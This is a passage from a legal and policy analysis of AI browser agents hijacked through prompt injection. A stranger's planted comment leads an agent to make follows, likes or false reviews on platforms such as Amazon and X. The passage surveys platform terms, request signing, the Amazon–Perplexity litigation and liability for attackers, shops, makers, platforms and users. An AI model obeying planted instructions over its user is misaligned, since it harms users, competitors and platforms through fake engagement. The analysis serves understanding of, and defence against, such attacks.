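| Platform | Rule on agents | A follow or like the user asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | The agent must identify itself, must not imitate a person and must stay away if Amazon asks | Allowed on those terms |
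| X | Software may use X's official interface but not operate the website | A browser agent breaks the rules, and X bans automated likes altogether |
| Reddit | Automated access only through Reddit's published interfaces | A browser agent probably breaks the rules |
| YouTube | Automated access needs permission | A browser agent probably breaks the rules |
| Facebook and Instagram | The spam policy limits very frequent activity | One like at a normal pace doesn't break that policy |

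Where a platform bans browser agents altogether, a follow the user asked an agent to make breaks the rules just as much as one made by a hijacked agent. This discourages users from reporting a hijacking, because they would have to admit using a banned agent. X warns that automating its website can lead to permanent suspension.

Amazon's customers accept responsibility for all activity under their accounts. They also promise that anything they post is accurate, and agree to cover claims against Amazon that result from it. Read literally, these terms would require an account owner whose agent posted a false contamination warning to compensate Amazon if the seller sued it. X also tells users that they are "ultimately responsible" for what applications do with their accounts.

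X's rules for app developers fit hijacking better. A developer who has a user's permission to access the account must also describe the automated actions and get the user's express consent to them. A follow prompted only by a stranger's comment would break this rule, and the developer would be at fault. However, X wrote the rule mainly for apps that connect through its official login system, so it may not cover an agent that clicks in the user's own browser.

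### Proving which agent is visiting

Amazon's terms require an agent to put its name in the user-agent string, a line in each request that identifies the software sending it. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a record of changes to companies' terms, shows that the rule still applied in August 2026. But the name is only text, so any program can send it, and an agent can leave it out.

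Web Bot Auth, a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, is harder to forge. The agent's maker creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website. The maker's software signs each request with the private key. The signature typically covers the name of the site the agent is visiting, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature takes effect and expires.

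The site looks up the public key and checks that the signature matches the request and hasn't expired. Nobody can make a matching signature without the private key, and a signature copied from a request to one site fails on another.

Cloudflare helped develop the method and checks signatures for the websites it protects. OpenAI signed requests from its ChatGPT agent, which it has since retired. Amazon's cloud division offers signing to developers whose agents use its hosted browser, and Visa has used the same method to build a scheme for shopping agents. These agents run on servers, where the maker can guard the private key. Signing is harder for an agent in the user's own browser, because the key might have to be stored on the user's computer, where someone could copy it.

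A signature proves which agent acted but not whose wishes it carried out, so a follow made by a hijacked agent would also have a valid signature. The usual signature doesn't cover which button the agent pressed. If it did, it would prove that the agent followed a particular shop, but not that the user wanted it to.

To prove that, the user would have to sign a record of the request. Google's AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, uses signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Doing the same for every follow would mean the user had to confirm each one first.

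### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Disclosure would help a platform tell agents' follows from people's when it looks for suspicious surges. A signature would identify the agent at its first request, whereas the FP-Agent classifier needed up to three minutes of behaviour. The platform would also know which maker to ask about the follows.

The privacy objection is that every site would learn which AI product a visitor uses. The signature would reveal little else if all of a maker's users shared one key, but a separate key for each user would let different sites recognise the same person. Some people also use agents because a disability makes websites hard to operate, and they may not want sites to know that.

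Identification also makes an agent easier to block. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user, while Amazon compares agents to delivery services, which identify themselves to the businesses they deal with. Critics suspect that Amazon's rules are partly meant to keep out competitors, because Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus.

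In September 2026 Amazon blocked Meta's new assistant, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, while Meta had said that Muse couldn't see users' passwords. Amazon presumably recognised Muse in some other way, since it was able to block it.

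Requiring AI agents to identify themselves would probably help against fake engagement if platforms used that information to decide how much an action should count. If platforms used it to exclude rival agents, agent makers would have a strong reason not to disclose, and the agents that still identified themselves would be those causing the least trouble. A rule could require disclosure and limit the reasons for blocking, but it would then force private companies to admit certain software.

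### Amazon against Perplexity

The leading dispute about agents in customers' accounts concerns purchases that the customers wanted. Before Comet was released, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025, and a district court granted it a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026.

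Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, writes that to win a civil claim under the federal law, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information. The company must also show that it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

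The deciding question in the case was who had accessed Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about where to go next, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The judges reasoned that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so they concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help. The California claim failed for the same reason.

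Amazon's best precedent was Facebook's 2016 win against Power Ventures, a company that used members' accounts with their permission. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the case means that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with it. If the third party continues after a formal demand to stop, its access is unauthorised. The appeals judges in Amazon's case said the earlier court had focused on authorisation and had assumed that Power Ventures was the one accessing Facebook.

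They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals for browsing with an AI assistant. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September.

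The decision is narrow. In passages quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges decline to say whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in tort, the law of civil wrongs. They also leave Amazon free to set terms for its users. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Ropes & Gray cite an earlier case as a sign that contract claims can work. The data company hiQ had beaten LinkedIn on the hacking law, but later agreed to a $500,000 judgment after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

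The ruling is hard to apply to hijacking because the judges had in mind an assistant that carries out its user's directions. The user of a hijacked agent tells it to visit a page, where instructions in a stranger's comment lead it to follow an account. No court seems to have decided whether that follow counts as access by the user, by the stranger or by nobody.

### The person who planted the text

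The reasoning that helped Perplexity could also help an attacker. Perplexity sent instructions to a tool on the user's computer, and the judges held that this was not in itself access to Amazon. An attacker who plants a comment also only sends instructions to that tool. Another difficulty is that the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that using permitted access for an improper purpose isn't hacking, and the user's session is allowed to press the follow button.

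But Perplexity acted with the user's consent, which the attacker lacks. Prosecutors could also use another part of the federal law, which makes it a crime to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally cause damage to a computer. Damage includes impairing the integrity of data, which might describe a false follower count. That argument appears to be untested. To bring a civil case, the platform would also need to show $5,000 in losses. Twenty false follows are worth far less, but the cost of investigating them can count towards the total.

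Samy's case is the closest precedent. He pleaded guilty in 2007 under a different part of the California law, which bans knowingly introducing a "computer contaminant", and received three years' probation and community service. A contaminant is a set of computer instructions designed, for example, to alter or transmit information without its owner's permission. The MySpace worm plainly fit that definition, but it's less clear whether an English sentence written for an AI agent is a set of computer instructions.

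Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may be easier to apply. It makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to get unauthorised access to a program or data. Another offence covers unauthorised acts intended to impair the reliability of data. Both concern what the offender makes a computer do, so it matters less whose browser contacted the site.

A platform can act against the attacker without any of these laws. The attacker usually needs an account to post the comment, and the platform can close that account for breaking its terms, although the attacker may open another.

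### The shop that gains

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews and testimonials, 16 CFR Part 465, took effect in October 2024. It covers fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers and likes. An indicator is fake if it comes from a bot or a hijacked account, or otherwise doesn't reflect a real person's activities or opinions. The rule doesn't define "hijacked account", and a company might argue that the term covers only stolen accounts. A follow made by a hijacked agent should still be fake under the last part of the definition, because it doesn't reflect the account owner's opinion.

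The reference to bots, read literally, might also cover a follow that the user asked an agent to make. The rest of the definition suggests that the Commission was concerned with false signals, not the software that delivers real ones, but no court seems to have settled the question.

The rule bans selling followers that the seller knew or should have known were fake, if buyers can use them to misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose. It also bans buying or procuring them for such a purpose, under the same knowledge test. A shop that pays a marketing firm for 2,000 followers at a few cents each could therefore be liable without knowing that the firm used planted text. This test is stricter than one that requires proof of actual knowledge, which investigators never found against the broadband companies in the New York comments case.

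To get a civil penalty, which can exceed $50,000 per violation, the Commission must also show that the business knew, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it.

A shop that did nothing to get the followers hasn't bought or procured them, which protects an honest shop if a competitor plants text to get it into trouble. Petition signatures and political votes are mostly outside the rule, because the rule requires a commercial purpose. It's also uncertain whether followers on a marketplace measure "social media influence".

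The rule separately bars businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, including false reviews of competitors. If a seller's planted text makes an agent post a false contamination warning, the Commission could argue that the seller created the review, and the seller would reply that the agent wrote it. No court appears to have decided the question.

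British law bans submitting a fake review or commissioning someone else to submit one. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a review is fake if it claims to be based on a person's genuine experience but isn't, even if the account's owner is innocent. This definition could also cover some reviews that users wanted, such as when an agent combines other customers' opinions and presents them as its user's own experience. EU consumer law also bans traders from commissioning false reviews and "social endorsements", which include likes.

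### The agent's maker

The Amazon ruling gives the maker of an agent that runs in the user's browser some protection, at least from the hacking law in the western states. A maker that runs the agent on its own servers is more exposed. Ropes & Gray note that the result might be different if the maker's servers contacted the website directly. OpenAI could therefore count as the one accessing the site when a user runs ChatGPT's cloud browser. No court seems to have decided whether it does.

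A competing shop might sue the agent's maker for negligence, arguing that the maker knew about prompt injection and still let the agent press follow buttons without asking the user. The shop would have to show that it lost sales because of the false follows, which is hard when each campaign moves a ranking by one place. Courts in many US states also limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. The maker would point out that prompt injection has no complete fix, and the shop could answer that an agent asked only for a summary doesn't need to press follow buttons.

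### The platform

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess serious risks from their services each year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must include how "inauthentic use or automated exploitation" contributes to those risks, which fits hijacking well because the wording doesn't require the accounts to be fake. But the duty covers broad risks, such as harm to elections or consumer protection, so a few hundred false followers for a coffee shop may not qualify.

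Under the Act, a platform must also normally give its reasons when it suspends an account or makes someone's content less visible for breaking its terms, and most platforms must let the user appeal. Suspending the 109,400 accounts flagged in the earlier example could therefore produce many appeals. It's less clear whether a platform must notify anyone when it leaves a follow out of a ranking, since the follower's own content is no less visible.

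In Britain, businesses that publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. It is still unclear which steps are reasonable for reviews written by hijacked agents. Searching for comments addressed to AI agents would be an inexpensive first step.

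American platforms have fewer duties. Federal law generally protects them from liability for what other people post, and the Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews exempts businesses that merely host reviews.

### The user

Users are unlikely to be punished under the laws on hacking or fake reviews, because they neither intended the action nor had reason to know about it. Their main risk comes from the contracts they accepted. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the Amazon ruling means for Perplexity's users if the company is not liable. Amazon could bring claims against them, including for breaking its terms. Goldman also warns that people would face legal risk in everyday browsing if they had to check every site's terms before sending an agent there.

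Platforms are more likely to suspend users than to sue them, because suing thousands of customers over one follow each would make no commercial sense. A British or EU user could argue that a term holding them responsible for an instruction a stranger planted is unfair and therefore not binding. An EU user could also appeal the suspension under the Digital Services Act. Either way, the user would have to explain that an agent had acted on text from a page they may never have read, and the agent's records might not show which page it was.
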